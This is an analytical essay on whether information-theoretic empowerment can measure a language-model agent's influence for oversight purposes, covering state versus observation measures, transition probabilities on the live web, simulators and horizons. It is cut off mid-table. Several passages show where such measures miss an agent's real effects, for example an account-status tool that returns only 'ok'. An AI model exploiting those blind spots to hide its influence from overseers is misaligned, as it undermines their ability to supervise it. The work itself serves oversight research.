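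The method makes training examples by cutting a finished program at a random point and finding the longest continuation whose overall probability stays above a threshold. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.50. With a threshold of 0.80, roughly the value used in simulation, the assistant learns to suggest three tokens and stop. The bound justifies this because a predictable next token has low entropy, so the person gives up little influence by letting the assistant write it.

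The simulations used 554 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with the language model Gemma-3-27B playing the programmer. Ellis and colleagues report that their method raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over assistants that had learned to continue the same programs without the entropy rule. It also did best on a measure that lowers the score of a correct solution according to how much text the programmer had to read and write. For example, a correct solution that took 1,000 tokens of reading and 200 of writing scores 0.82 instead of 1. Gemma had also written every program in the training data, so the assistants had learned to predict the same model that they later assisted. This is less worrying because the method also led on both measures in a second simulation, where Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer.

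Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. One was a baseline, an untrained model whose suggestions stopped at 20 tokens. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, for 25 minutes alone and 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order.

| Result | Entropy-trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
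| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The difference in relevance could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The preference (p = 0.015) and the difference in accepted suggestions (p = 0.0002) are less likely to be. But the trained assistant also interrupted less often and suggested about half as much text each time, so the human study can't show how much of the preference came from its choice of stopping points and how much from brevity. The simulations are better evidence on that because they included several assistants whose suggestions had short fixed lengths.

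Ellis and colleagues test next-token entropy as a training signal for assistants. They don't measure anyone's influence on the world, and didn't set out to. A programmer who typed random characters would have the highest next-token entropy. An overseer who applied the same bound to an autonomous agent would learn how unpredictable its text is, but not what its code does when run.

### What the agent can observe

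Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv ended the channel at the agent's sensors. Salge and colleagues explain why: an agent has to be able to sense an effect to reproduce it. They therefore describe empowerment as a measure of both an agent's control and its ability to perceive that control. They also expect evolution to select against actuators whose effects an animal can't perceive.

Measuring empowerment over an agent's own observations is sensible for an animal deciding where to go, but it leaves out much of what matters to a person overseeing a language-model agent. An agent that sends one of 16 emails and gets no reply before the horizon ends has no empowerment over its observations, although the email may cost the customer money. If the customer does reply in time, the measure captures only as much of the effect as the reply reveals.

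Permissions make the problem worse. Suppose an agent can set a customer's account to one of eight statuses and read the record back, which gives it three bits of empowerment. An administrator then removes its read permission, and the write tool returns "ok" for every status. Measured from the agent's observations, its empowerment over the account falls to zero, even though it can still change the status. A private scratch file that the agent can read back still gives it thousands of bits. An overseer relying on these figures would focus on the scratch file and overlook the agent's control over the account.

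*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) aims to compare how much control AI systems achieve per joule of energy. Its default measure is observation empowerment, measured from the agent's actions to its sensor readings. It allows state empowerment when the analyst has the full state of the environment, as in a simulator, and asks that any use of it be flagged explicitly. An agent on the open internet has no such simulator, which is a practical argument for using observations. The harness already logs them, and nobody has to list the variables of the world.

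### Empowerment over histories

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines empowerment using only what passes between the agent and its surroundings, without referring to a state of the world. It starts with an interface, made up of a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations. A history is any sequence that alternates between actions and observations. An agent is a rule that gives the probability of each next action after each history, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation. A transcript that alternates tool calls and results is already a history in this sense.

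The definition builds on Philippe Capdepuy's doctoral thesis of 2011. Capdepuy used directed information, which allows for feedback, and maximised over a class of agents $\Lambda$ instead of a list of action sequences. His version always counts from the first step and covers actions and observations over the same stretch of time. Abel and colleagues let the analyst choose two separate windows, from action $a$ to action $b$ and from observation $c$ to observation $d$:

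$$\mathfrak{E}^{a:b}_{c:d}(\Lambda,e) = \max_{\lambda\in\Lambda} I(A_{a:b}\to O_{c:d}),$$

$$I(A_{a:b}\to O_{c:d}) = \sum_{i=\max(a,c)}^{d} I\big(A_{a:\min(b,i)};\,O_i \mid A_{1:a-1},\,O_{1:i-1}\big).$$

Here $e$ is the environment and $\lambda$ is one agent from the class. The sum is ordinary directed information restricted to the two windows and also conditioned on any actions before step $a$. The $\min(b,i)$ excludes actions that come after the observation.

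For example, an agent labels a support ticket with one of four colours, chosen with equal probability, at step 1, does something unrelated at step 2 and looks up the ticket at step 3. If the labelling tool returns only "ok", the agent first sees the colour at step 3, so an action window of step 1 and an observation window of step 3 give two bits. If the tool returns the colour immediately, the same windows give zero, because the observation at step 1 already predicts the one at step 3. An observation window covering all three steps gives two bits in both cases. An analyst who looked only at late observations would miss an effect that the agent saw early.

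The class $\Lambda$ determines how much the agent's own abilities affect the value. If $\Lambda$ contains only agents that commit to their actions in advance, and the channel ends at the last observation, the value is the original empowerment. If it contains a single agent, there is nothing to maximise, and the value describes what that agent does. Abel and colleagues suggest narrowing the class to reflect a robot's body or a limited computing budget. Narrowing it can never increase the value.

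A language model's empowerment can depend heavily on which rules for choosing text the analyst considers. Suppose the interface includes a login form that takes a 16-character password. One possible rule types the right password, so an analyst who treats the password as fixed and maximises over every rule will find the account within reach of any model, even one that produces random letters. If the analyst considers only what a particular model does under some set of prompts, the account is within reach only if one of those prompts leads the model to the password. This narrower class is closer to what people usually mean by capability, but the empowerment value then depends on how hard the analyst has looked for effective prompts.

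The definition removes the need for a world state, but the interface still has to be finite, which a limit on message length ensures. The environment rule still has to give the probability of every observation after every history, which amounts to the transition probabilities in another form. The analyst also has to choose the class and the windows.

The maximisation is still difficult. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, describe directed information as very hard to optimise directly in Markov decision processes. They study plasticity, Abel and colleagues' name for the influence of observations on actions, which is the reverse of empowerment. To map plasticity and empowerment in a world with two states and two actions, they tried every policy on a grid with steps of 0.01, about 10,000 in all. A world with 35 states had too many histories to analyse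 one by one. They made the problem manageable by replacing directed information with a step-by-step recursion, but policies that scored equally under the recursion differed in their total plasticity.

Under the history-based definition, an email still adds nothing to the agent's empowerment if the agent never observes its effects. Directed information works for any pair of sequences, so an overseer could replace the agent's observations with a log of customer records. The agent must then have no advance information about changes to the records beyond what is in the log. Otherwise its actions will appear to cause changes it only predicted, just as carrying an umbrella because of a forecast can appear to cause rain. The overseer also has to decide what the log should record, which means choosing a description of the world.

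### How finely to describe the world

In a grid game, the state is the set of variables the programmer defined. In a sandbox, an analyst could in principle use the entire contents of the disk and memory. For an agent on the open internet, nobody has a list of the variables. Even where a list exists, the empowerment value depends on how detailed the list is.

Suppose an agent always saves the same report but can first wait any whole number of seconds up to an hour, so only the file's modification time varies. If the state includes that time to the second, there are 3,600 outcomes and the agent has 11.8 bits of empowerment. If it includes the time only to the minute, there are 60 outcomes and the agent has 5.9 bits. If it includes only the file's contents, the agent has zero empowerment.

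Empowerment over continuous quantities may have no upper limit. An agent that can set a thermostat anywhere in a 20-degree range has 4.3 bits if the analyst distinguishes whole degrees, 7.6 bits at tenths of a degree and 11.0 at hundredths, and each further decimal place adds 3.3 bits. Takahashi and Hayashi note that the mutual information can diverge in an idealised world without noise, but stays finite for real robots because heat and imperfect sensors blur fine distinctions. They propose fixing a resolution $\varepsilon$, or an explicit model of the noise, and counting only distinctions coarser than that. Anyone comparing systems has to report this choice and hold it constant, and the resulting numbers are relative to the benchmark.

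Noise does little to limit a language-model agent's empowerment. A disk returns every character exactly as the agent wrote it, so empowerment stays finite only because storage and message length are finite. There is also no obvious resolution $\varepsilon$ for text. An analyst can ignore a hundredth of a degree because people can't feel it, but changing one letter turns "now" into "not". Fixing a resolution for text means deciding which texts count as the same, and the number of characters that differ is a poor guide.

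Another option is to leave the state unchanged and read only part of it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) defines the sensor reading as $Y = CX$, where $X$ is a list of numbers describing the state and the matrix $C$ selects the relevant ones. If $C$ keeps every number, the reading is the full state. The paper also adds noise to the reading to keep the capacity finite.

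Flocking simulations have been used to argue that the choice of sensor matters. In one, 125 agents that each maximised their own empowerment split into two bands heading in opposite directions. In earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, agents that tried to keep as many distinct views as possible within reach flew together. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups had different objectives as well as different sensors.

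Leaving out part of the state cannot raise empowerment, because anything computed from the state carries no more information about the action than the state itself does. Empowerment computed for a coarse description is therefore a lower bound on empowerment for any finer description that contains it. For a language-model agent, the counterpart of the matrix is a list of chosen objects, such as particular files and records, and empowerment then measures the agent's influence over those objects alone.

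### The useless switches again

A lower bound can't be used to decide which of two situations is better, because adding detail can raise one value much more than another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed how large this effect can be with a robot that can give a person either seven useless switches, for an empowerment of 9 bits, or open routes to all four possible goals, for 3.70 bits. Their state consists of the switch positions and the person's location, which is either a hub or one of four rooms. Each goal is to enter a particular room. They count whole trajectories as outcomes, so flipping a switch at step 1 and flipping the same switch at step 2 are different outcomes.

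In general, with $m$ switches, $N$ goals and $T$ steps, the switches give $T\log_2(m+1)$ bits and the open routes give $\log_2(NT+1)$. The switches give more whenever $m \ge N+1$. With 1,000 switches, they would give 29.9 bits and the open routes 3.70. These values are for the full trajectory, and the same kind of counting gives values for other descriptions of the same world.

| What the state records | Seven switches, routes blocked (bits) | Routes open, switches frozen (bits) |
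|---|---|---|
| Room and switches at every step | 9.00 | 3.70 |
| Room and switches at the end | 6.00 | 2.32 |
| Room at every step | 0 | 3.70 |
| Room at the end | 0 | 2.32 |

Three steps can flip at most three of the seven switches, so there are 64 possible final arrangements, or 6 bits. With the routes open, the person can end in the hub or any of the four rooms, so there are 5 possible outcomes, or 2.32 bits.

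If the state records only the room, the useful interface has higher empowerment, whether the analyst reads the state at every step or only at the end. But to choose that state, the analyst would have to know that the person's goals concern rooms, and much of the appeal of empowerment was that nobody had to supply the goals.

Knowing which variables matter isn't enough to tell whether the person gets what they want. Suppose the robot opens the routes but rewires them so that every command leads to a wrong room. The person can still produce the same 13 histories, so the capacity is still 3.70 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for the information that a person's behaviour reveals about their goal. In a case with two goals, a working interface delivers the intended goal 90% of the time and one with swapped outcomes never does, but the information is 0.9 bits for both. Swapping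 the descriptions of a language-model agent's two tools, so that "archive" deletes a record and "delete" archives it, also leaves its capacity unchanged. If the agent trusts the descriptions, it will delete the records it meant to keep.

Low empowerment is more informative than high empowerment here. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the information a trajectory gives about a person's goal can never exceed the person's empowerment over trajectories. If someone could reliably attain any one of four mutually exclusive goals, their trajectory would give two bits of information about their goal, so empowerment below two bits rules that ability out. Applying this argument to a language-model agent requires the true empowerment or an upper bound on it, which sampled behaviour generally doesn't supply.

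Empowerment can also mislead when there are no useless outcomes. The same researchers generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and no interface was scrambled. In 57.8% of the environments, the state with the most empowerment was also the one that revealed the most about the person's goal. Picking a state at random would do far worse, but the researchers describe the setting as favourable to agreement, and agreement fell when they enlarged the sets of actions and outcomes.

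### The reply that empowerment is relative

Defenders of empowerment can answer that none of this is a defect, because the measure was always relative to an agent's sensors and actuators. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that applying it involves choices that can affect the result. Takahashi and Hayashi treat empowerment as a property of the interface between an agent and its environment. A bat and a fish have different options in the same world because their bodies differ. On this view, a language-model agent's tools are its actuators, its tool results are its sensors, and the empowerment value is correct for an agent with that equipment.

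The reply works for the original purpose. An agent that compares two places it could go uses the same sensors and actuators in both, so both empowerment values depend on the same equipment. Similarly, if a language-model agent could start a task with or without a database password, the analyst can keep the harness and the state description fixed and measure how much empowerment the password adds. The answer may still vary with the state description, as the table of switches shows, but both values describe the same agent.

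Salge and colleagues go further and hold that an agent can change its body completely and still have a comparable empowerment value. They cite examples from earlier work that range from money in a bank account to the sugar around a bacterium, all of which the same formula can handle. The formula can certainly be applied to each, and all the results come out in bits. Whether the bits are worth comparing is a separate matter. Two invented office agents make a simple test:

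- The notes agent can write one of 256 notes in a private file that it can read back, and can approve or refuse one refund.
- The accounts agent can set one customer's account to any of 16 statuses.

The tools for refunds and accounts return "ok" whatever the agent chooses.

| Where the analyst reads the outcome | Notes agent (bits) | Accounts agent (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Every file and record | 9 | 4 |
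| Customer records only | 1 | 4 |
| The agent's own observations | 8 | 0 |

Every figure is exact, so a better estimator would not settle which agent has more influence. On the relativity reply, all six values are correct. But a manager deciding which agent needs closer supervision gets opposite answers from the table. To choose between them, the manager must first judge whether customer records matter more than private notes, and the formula only calculates what follows from that judgment.

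The comparison with bats and fish fails here because evolution settled their sensors long before anyone measured their empowerment, and those sensors change slowly. A developer can, in a few minutes, change the refund tool to return the full record instead of "ok", which would add a bit to the notes agent's observations without giving it any new power over customers. Salge and colleagues would count a new sensor as a gain in empowerment, and it is one for an organism that needs to find its way around. An overseer cares about what the agent does to other people, so it makes more sense to measure the channel at those people's end, through the records and messages that reach them.

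The empowerment values of two agents can be compared if the agents work on copies of the same database and the analyst fixes the list of records and the level of detail before either agent runs. A difference between the values is then a difference in influence over those records. Two models behind the same harness have the same value unless the analyst uses a narrower class of agents or measures their actual behaviour. Agents that act on the open web are harder to compare. If one edits an encyclopaedia and the other books flights, the analyst has to decide how many distinguishable edits equal one flight before putting both on a single scale.

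## Finding the transition probabilities when the environment is the open internet

After defining a language-model agent's states and actions, an analyst still needs $p(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, to calculate the agent's empowerment. Jung and colleagues note that early work on empowerment assumed these probabilities were known, which was reasonable for small worlds that the researchers had programmed themselves. Nobody has these probabilities for a hotel-booking website. An analyst would have to measure them by putting the website in state $s$, having the agent take action $a$, recording the outcome, and resetting the website to $s$ for the next trial.

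### Counting outcomes from the same start

Estimating the transition probabilities is easy for the taxi on its five-by-five grid, which has 500 states and six actions, or 3,000 state-action pairs. A thousand trials of each pair would usually put the estimates within about three percentage points of the true probabilities, and a computer can simulate the three million moves in seconds. Longer horizons need no extra trials because the analyst can chain the one-step probabilities. In an example by Jung and colleagues, an action keeps the agent in state 1 with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise moves it to state 2. The same action never leads straight back from state 2 to state 1, so the probability of being in state 1 after taking it twice is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chaining works only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next.

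Too few trials make an agent look more influential than it is. Suppose an agent has two actions and the outcome is a coin toss whichever one it takes, so its empowerment is zero. If the analyst tries each action once, the outcomes differ half of the time, and when they do, the calculation gives one bit. The error can be much larger on a news site that updates every minute. An agent that sends the site 100 different requests, one a minute, receives 100 different pages, and the calculation gives 6.6 bits even if the site ignores what the requests contain.

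### Why a live website can't be rewound

Suppose an agent is booking a hotel room. Between two visits to the hotel's website, other customers book rooms and the hotel changes its prices. The server also stores information that it doesn't display, such as the agent's earlier searches or a fraud score. If the agent books the last room, the analyst can't repeat the trial. Cancelling the booking doesn't restore the starting state either, because the hotel keeps a record of the cancellation and may charge a fee. Another company's business software has the same problems, and the company can also replace it overnight.

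Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, study a small world with some of these features. An agent moves on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners, and can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. In one version, food appears and disappears at fixed rates regardless of where the agent is. In the other, a visit can also use up the food. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote can still calculate the agent's empowerment because they set the rates themselves. The same approach would work for a website if the analyst knew its rates and they stayed fixed. If the hotel rewrites its booking software every few weeks, there are no fixed rates to learn.

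An analyst could treat every visit as another trial from the same start, but the answer then depends on which visits they group together. Suppose the hotel has a free room on half of all visits, and the agent can either request a booking or do nothing. If the analyst groups all the visits, a request succeeds half of the time, and the capacity is 0.32 bits. If they separate the visits by availability, the capacity is one bit when there is a room and zero when there isn't, which averages 0.5 bits. Adding the date, the price and the agent's search history to the description of the start makes the visits in each group more alike but leaves fewer of them, and a complete description leaves only one.

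### Actions the agent has never taken

Logs of past behaviour are usually the easiest data to get, but they contain only the actions the agent took, and capacity depends on every action it could take. Suppose an agent can make two calls to a customer database, one that reads a record and one that deletes it. In 10,000 logged calls, the agent always read the record, and the record stayed in the database.

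| What the delete call would do | Record remains after a read | Record remains after a delete | Effective empowerment (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the database blocks it | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the record half of the time | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.32 |
| Always delete the record | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |

All three channels fit the logs perfectly, and a million more logged reads wouldn't help to choose between them.

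The range of possible empowerment values grows with the number of untried actions. If the tried actions have a capacity of $C$ bits, then $k$ untried ones can raise it to at most $\log_2(2^C + k)$, which happens when each always produces an outcome that no other action produces. An agent that has tried three calls, got three different results, and left 1,000 others untried could have an empowerment of anywhere from 1.58 to 9.97 bits. The lower figure is a valid lower bound if the analyst has the right probabilities for the three calls.

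Logs can also give the wrong transition probabilities for actions the agent did take, if its choices are correlated with what would have happened anyway. For example, if the agent deletes only records that a nightly job is about to remove, its calls appear to work even if the database blocks them. Choosing the calls at random would rule this out, but on a live system that means deleting customers' records at random.

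### Other agents in the channel

Much of what an agent meets online is software that reacts to it, such as pricing algorithms, fraud filters and other language-model agents. If $b$ is the other program's action and $\pi(b\mid s,a)$ is its policy, the agent's channel is

$$p(s'\mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi(b\mid s,a)\,p(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

If a supplier changes the model behind its sales chatbot, $\pi$ changes, and so can the empowerment of every agent that negotiates with it.

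Transition probabilities are harder to find when another program adapts to how often the agent takes each action. Suppose an agent can send a message or stay silent each hour, and a spam filter blocks anyone who writes in more than 10% of hours. An analyst who tests the agent occasionally finds that every message arrives and calculates one bit of empowerment. But the agent can reach one bit only by sending a message in half of the hours, and the filter would then block it. At 10%, the highest rate the filter allows, the agent has 0.47 bits. The usual calculation fails because it assumes that the channel stays the same however often the agent takes each action. The analyst can restore a fixed channel by adding the filter's message count to the state and using a longer horizon, but this requires knowing the filter's rule, which its operator has good reason to keep secret.

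Shah and colleagues start from a single-agent formula that they say doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents. In their multi-agent version, each agent treats the others' actions as noise in its own channel. An algorithm adjusts each agent's mixture of actions in turn until it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own mixture.

For example, if an agent's actions add a variance of 3 to a one-dimensional sensor reading, and the sensor noise has a variance of 1, the agent's empowerment is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+3/1) = 1$ bit. If another agent's actions add a variance of 2, the total noise variance rises to 3 and the first agent's empowerment falls to $\tfrac12\log_2(1+3/3) = 0.5$ bits.

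The method requires equations for how all the agents' actions jointly change the world, and it assumes that every agent chooses its mixture of actions to maximise its own empowerment. Neither is realistic when one of the agents is a pricing algorithm that maximises profit by a private formula.

### Running a copy

An analyst can avoid the live web by running a copy of part of it. WebArena, for example, is a set of self-hosted websites, including a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a map. If the analyst saves a snapshot of the servers, they can restore it after each trial and try a different action from the same starting state.

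Ordinary logs are a poor substitute for snapshots, even when they come from a copy of a website. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses recorded WebArena runs to compare the effects of different actions from the same page. Each run contains only the action the agent took at each step, so the researchers combined the outcomes from pages that occurred in several runs. From 2,839 runs, they obtained 7,730 pages with at least two recorded actions, though they acknowledge that the data doesn't cover every possible action on those pages. They also counted two pages as the same if their accessibility trees, which are structured text descriptions of pages, matched. Two matching pages could still have different orders or permissions stored on the server.

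With snapshots, empowerment is well defined inside the copy, and an analyst can measure it if the list of actions and the horizon are short. But the value describes only the copy. A copied shop has no other customers, fraud department or warehouse, so an order placed there changes only a database entry. Restoring a snapshot also doesn't undo what the agent does on outside servers, such as following a link to the real web or sending a real email.

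### Learning a model from experience

Jung and colleagues' agent learns the unknown probabilities. It records each state, action and next state, and fits a Gaussian process regression model, which predicts the result of a new case from similar past cases. This suits tasks such as balancing a pole, where a slightly different angle leads to a slightly different movement. With text, a small difference can lead to a very different result. Orders 1041 and 1042 differ by one digit, but one may be refundable and the other not. A learned model's predictions for untried actions are also guesses. In the database example, the model could assign the untried delete call any of the three channels in the table without contradicting its training data.

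### Language models as simulators

A language model's training text describes far more software than any agent's logs do. An analyst could therefore give a language model the current page and a proposed action and have it write the next page. The analyst could restart this simulator and sample every action a thousand times, including dangerous ones. The accuracy of the resulting probabilities would depend on how well the language model predicts what websites and tools do.

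Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested how well language models predict an environment's responses. They used five text environments and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. Two of the environments resemble an office agent's work: WebShop, a simulated online shop, and StableToolBench, a benchmark of software tool calls. They prompted seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and trained two smaller models on recorded interactions, including about 70,000 runs in WebShop. Because a correct answer can have many wordings, they also measured word overlap for StableToolBench. The prompted models scored 6% to 14% on word overlap, and the trained ones scored 79%.

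The test in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* is closer to what empowerment requires. One model describes the page that an action will lead to. A second model, the judge, receives the description and two real pages, one that resulted from the action and one that resulted from a different action at the same point, and picks the page that fits the description. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

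| Test | Prompted models | Models trained on recorded transitions |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, exact next response (Li and colleagues) | 57–66%, with three examples | 77–79% |
| StableToolBench, exact tool output (Li and colleagues) | 0% | 49% |
| WebArena, choosing between two pages (*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*) | 49–63% | 48–81% |

GPT-4o scored 49% on the last test, no better than guessing. This may understate its ability, because the judge didn't see the starting page or the action, so a correct but vague description would also fail. The two extremes among the trained models are more informative because they shared a base model and training data. The one trained to reproduce the whole next page scored 48%, and the one trained to make the results of different actions distinguishable scored 81%. A simulator can therefore learn to write plausible pages without capturing the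 differences between actions, and empowerment depends on those differences.

Small errors can also add up over several steps. Li and colleagues let agents act inside two trained simulators and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agents' success rate when acting in the real environment directly. For the two simulators, this ratio averaged 0.96 and 0.98 in ALFWorld, a household text game, and 0.67 and 0.76 in WebShop.

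*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, describes a similar result for agents that operate computers, which identified the next state fairly reliably but did much worse at planning whole procedures. It also reports that models have particular difficulty predicting changes the environment makes by itself, which are common on live websites. Newer models may do better on all these tests.

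A more accurate simulator wouldn't be enough, because the empowerment formula needs the probability of each outcome. Suppose a booking request succeeds 60% of the time. A simulator that always predicts success makes the best single guess, but it gives the agent one bit of empowerment instead of 0.41. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to predict users' replies, which vary from run to run. The model's reasoning included several plausible replies, but its final prediction contained only one. An analyst could sample many predictions and count them, but the frequencies would depend on the simulator's temperature as well as on the users.

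Simulator errors can raise or lower the empowerment estimate. A simulator that generates the same error page for 16 working buttons removes four bits, and one that generates a different confirmation for each of 16 dead buttons adds four.

Imperfect simulators are still useful for choosing actions. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* reports that GPT-4o completed 22% of tasks on the WebArena-Lite benchmark when it proposed five actions at each step and picked one, and 28% when it also saw the predicted results. Picking the best of five actions requires only a rough ranking, but computing a capacity in bits requires the probabilities themselves.

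### The reply that competent agents contain world models

A defender of empowerment could reply that any capable agent has already learned the missing probabilities. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves a version of this claim. It shows that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned its environment's transition probabilities, and that an observer can recover them from its choices.

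Their method gives the agent either-or goals. For example, a booking request succeeds 30% of the time, and the agent has to make ten requests. With its first action, it commits either to getting at most $k$ successes or to getting more than $k$. The chance of at most two successes is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A competent agent therefore switches its commitment between $k=2$ and $k=3$, which tells the observer that the probability is near 0.3. The error of the estimate satisfies

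$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The theorem by Richens and colleagues limits how far the estimate $\hat P$ recovered from an agent can be from the true transition probability $P$. The limit depends on $n$, the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and on the failure rate $\delta$, where the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. With $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the estimate is within 0.075 of the true value when that value is 0.5. When the true value is 0.001, the estimate is only guaranteed to be within 0.0047, almost five times the probability being estimated, so the theorem guarantees little about rare outcomes. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about these probabilities can be recovered from an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action.

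The theorem has conditions that an agent on the open internet doesn't obviously meet.

| Condition | On the open internet |
|---|---|
| The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees all of them fully | Servers hide most of what they store |
| Transition probabilities never change | Companies change their software, stock and prices |
| The agent can get from any state to any other | Nobody can unsend an email that someone has read |
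| The agent is deterministic | Only practically true at temperatures near zero |
| The failure rate holds for every goal up to the given depth | Checking it requires repeated trials |

Richens and colleagues found that the last condition can be relaxed in practice. They trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered probabilities still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. That world has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, each with a probability to recover. The taxi world has 1.5 million, and nobody can list the combinations for the web.

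*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and see only part of their environment. The goals must still refer to the true states. Cifuentes notes that an agent can be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities if its goals refer only to what it observes. An evaluator could give a web agent goals about a company's hidden records, but would need access to the company's server to tell whether the agent had achieved them.

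We also can't expect an agent to be uniformly competent across goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) proves that a suboptimal deterministic agent that reacts only to the current state eventually exceeds any fixed failure rate below 100% as goals get deeper. The paper therefore certifies an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Its algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. This can test an agent in a world the tester already knows, but it can't supply a missing probability.

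*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closest to giving an analyst a usable channel. The agent chooses between betting that a particular observation will follow a sequence of actions and taking a lottery with a known chance of winning. The analyst can infer the agent's probability for the observation from the chance at which it switches to the lottery, without listing hidden states. If the experimenter uses $K$ evenly spaced lottery chances, the average squared error is at most $2\bar\delta_K + 1/(4K^2)$, where $\bar\delta_K$ is the average fraction by which the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible. With ten lotteries and a shortfall of 1%, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

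An analyst could put these probabilities into the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm and get a capacity from the agent's actions to its observations. But the guarantee is an average over the tested bets and applies only to an agent that bets well. Finding out whether an agent bets well on a delete call that nobody has tried requires making the call. Recovering a compact model of the dynamics, instead of one probability at a time, takes further assumptions. Nayebi says these can hold in "restricted, resettable, finite-workflow deployments", where an analyst could also count the outcomes directly.

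## Setting the horizon when episodes reset

Even if an analyst can count outcomes in a resettable copy of a website, they must choose a horizon, or how long after an action to measure those outcomes. The horizon is usually a number of steps, but a language-model agent's steps have no standard length, and its run often ends before reaching the horizon. The harness may then delete everything the agent made.

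### The length of a step

Suppose two agents update customer records. One changes a single record per tool call, and each call takes 50 tokens and two seconds. The other writes scripts that each change 100 records and take 450 tokens and three minutes.

| Horizon | Records changed by the single-record agent | Records changed by the script agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 tool calls | 9 | 900 |
| 900 tokens | 18 | 200 |
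| 6 minutes | 180 | 200 |

The script agent gets 100 times as far as the other agent when the horizon is nine tool calls, but only about as far when the horizon is six minutes.

Song and colleagues count each browser action or tool call as one step. Under that rule, an agent that logs in to a website by typing the username and then the password takes two steps. An agent with a login tool is logged in after one step, when the first agent has only entered the username.

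Measuring the horizon in calls also makes the transition probabilities depend on the agent's speed. If a news page updates every minute, an agent that acts once a second will usually find the same page nine steps later, while an agent that acts once a minute will find that the page has updated nine times. Making the model faster therefore changes the channel, even if the website and the available actions stay the same.

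For conversations, the natural unit is a turn, meaning one prompt and its response. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, point out that one conversation gives two records, offset by half a turn. In the model's record, the action is the response and the next state is the following prompt, while in the user's record, the action is the prompt and the next state is the model's response. One step for the model therefore lasts until the next prompt arrives, which may be a second later if software writes it or a week later if a person does.

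The horizon could also be measured in hours of human work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts research tasks by how long they would take a person, and estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. This allows comparisons between agents that work at different speeds. But these hours are defined only for a given task, and empowerment is defined without one. Nobody can say how many human hours separate a tool call from a later state of a server without deciding what the agent was supposed to accomplish in between.

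### The geometric horizon

A fixed horizon of five steps misses an effect that appears at the sixth. Recent estimators avoid this cutoff by drawing the number of steps, $K$, at random from a geometric distribution:

$$P(K=k) = (1-\gamma)\gamma^k, \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

At a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$, the present state gets 10% of the weight, the next state 9% and the one after that 8.1%. An action can't change the present state, so the first 10% contributes nothing.

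When the gap is random, the amount of information can depend on whether the analyst knows its length. Suppose a lamp, now off, will start switching on and off at every step, and the agent chooses whether it is on at odd or even steps. If the analyst knows how many steps have passed, each later state reveals the choice, and the weighted total is 0.9 bits. An analyst who sees only the lamp gets less than 0.002 bits, because the lamp is on 47% of the time after one choice and 43% after the other. Song and colleagues' formula adds up the information gap by gap, as if the gap were known, but their estimator receives only the current observation, the action and the future observation. It therefore targets the smaller quantity unless the text reveals the time. The difference should usually be less extreme, because few real effects alternate like the lamp.

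### When the run ends first

The geometric distribution puts some of its weight on steps after an agent's run has ended. In a run with 20 observations, counting from the first, that share is $\gamma^{20}$, which is 12% at a discount of 0.9 and 82% at 0.99. Later actions have fewer steps left, so the average share over the whole run is higher, at 40% and 90%.

An analyst can handle the missing steps in three ways:

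- Truncating drops the weight after the end, which treats the agent as having no influence there.
- Padding repeats the final state forever.
- Renormalising rescales the weights of the remaining observations so that they sum to one.

The results differ most when an effect shows up late. In the table, the agent chooses between two outcomes at the first observation, and the choice contributes one bit wherever it is visible. The analyst knows the delay between the choice and its visible effect.

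| Where the choice is visible | Discount | Truncate (bits) | Pad (bits) | Renormalise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
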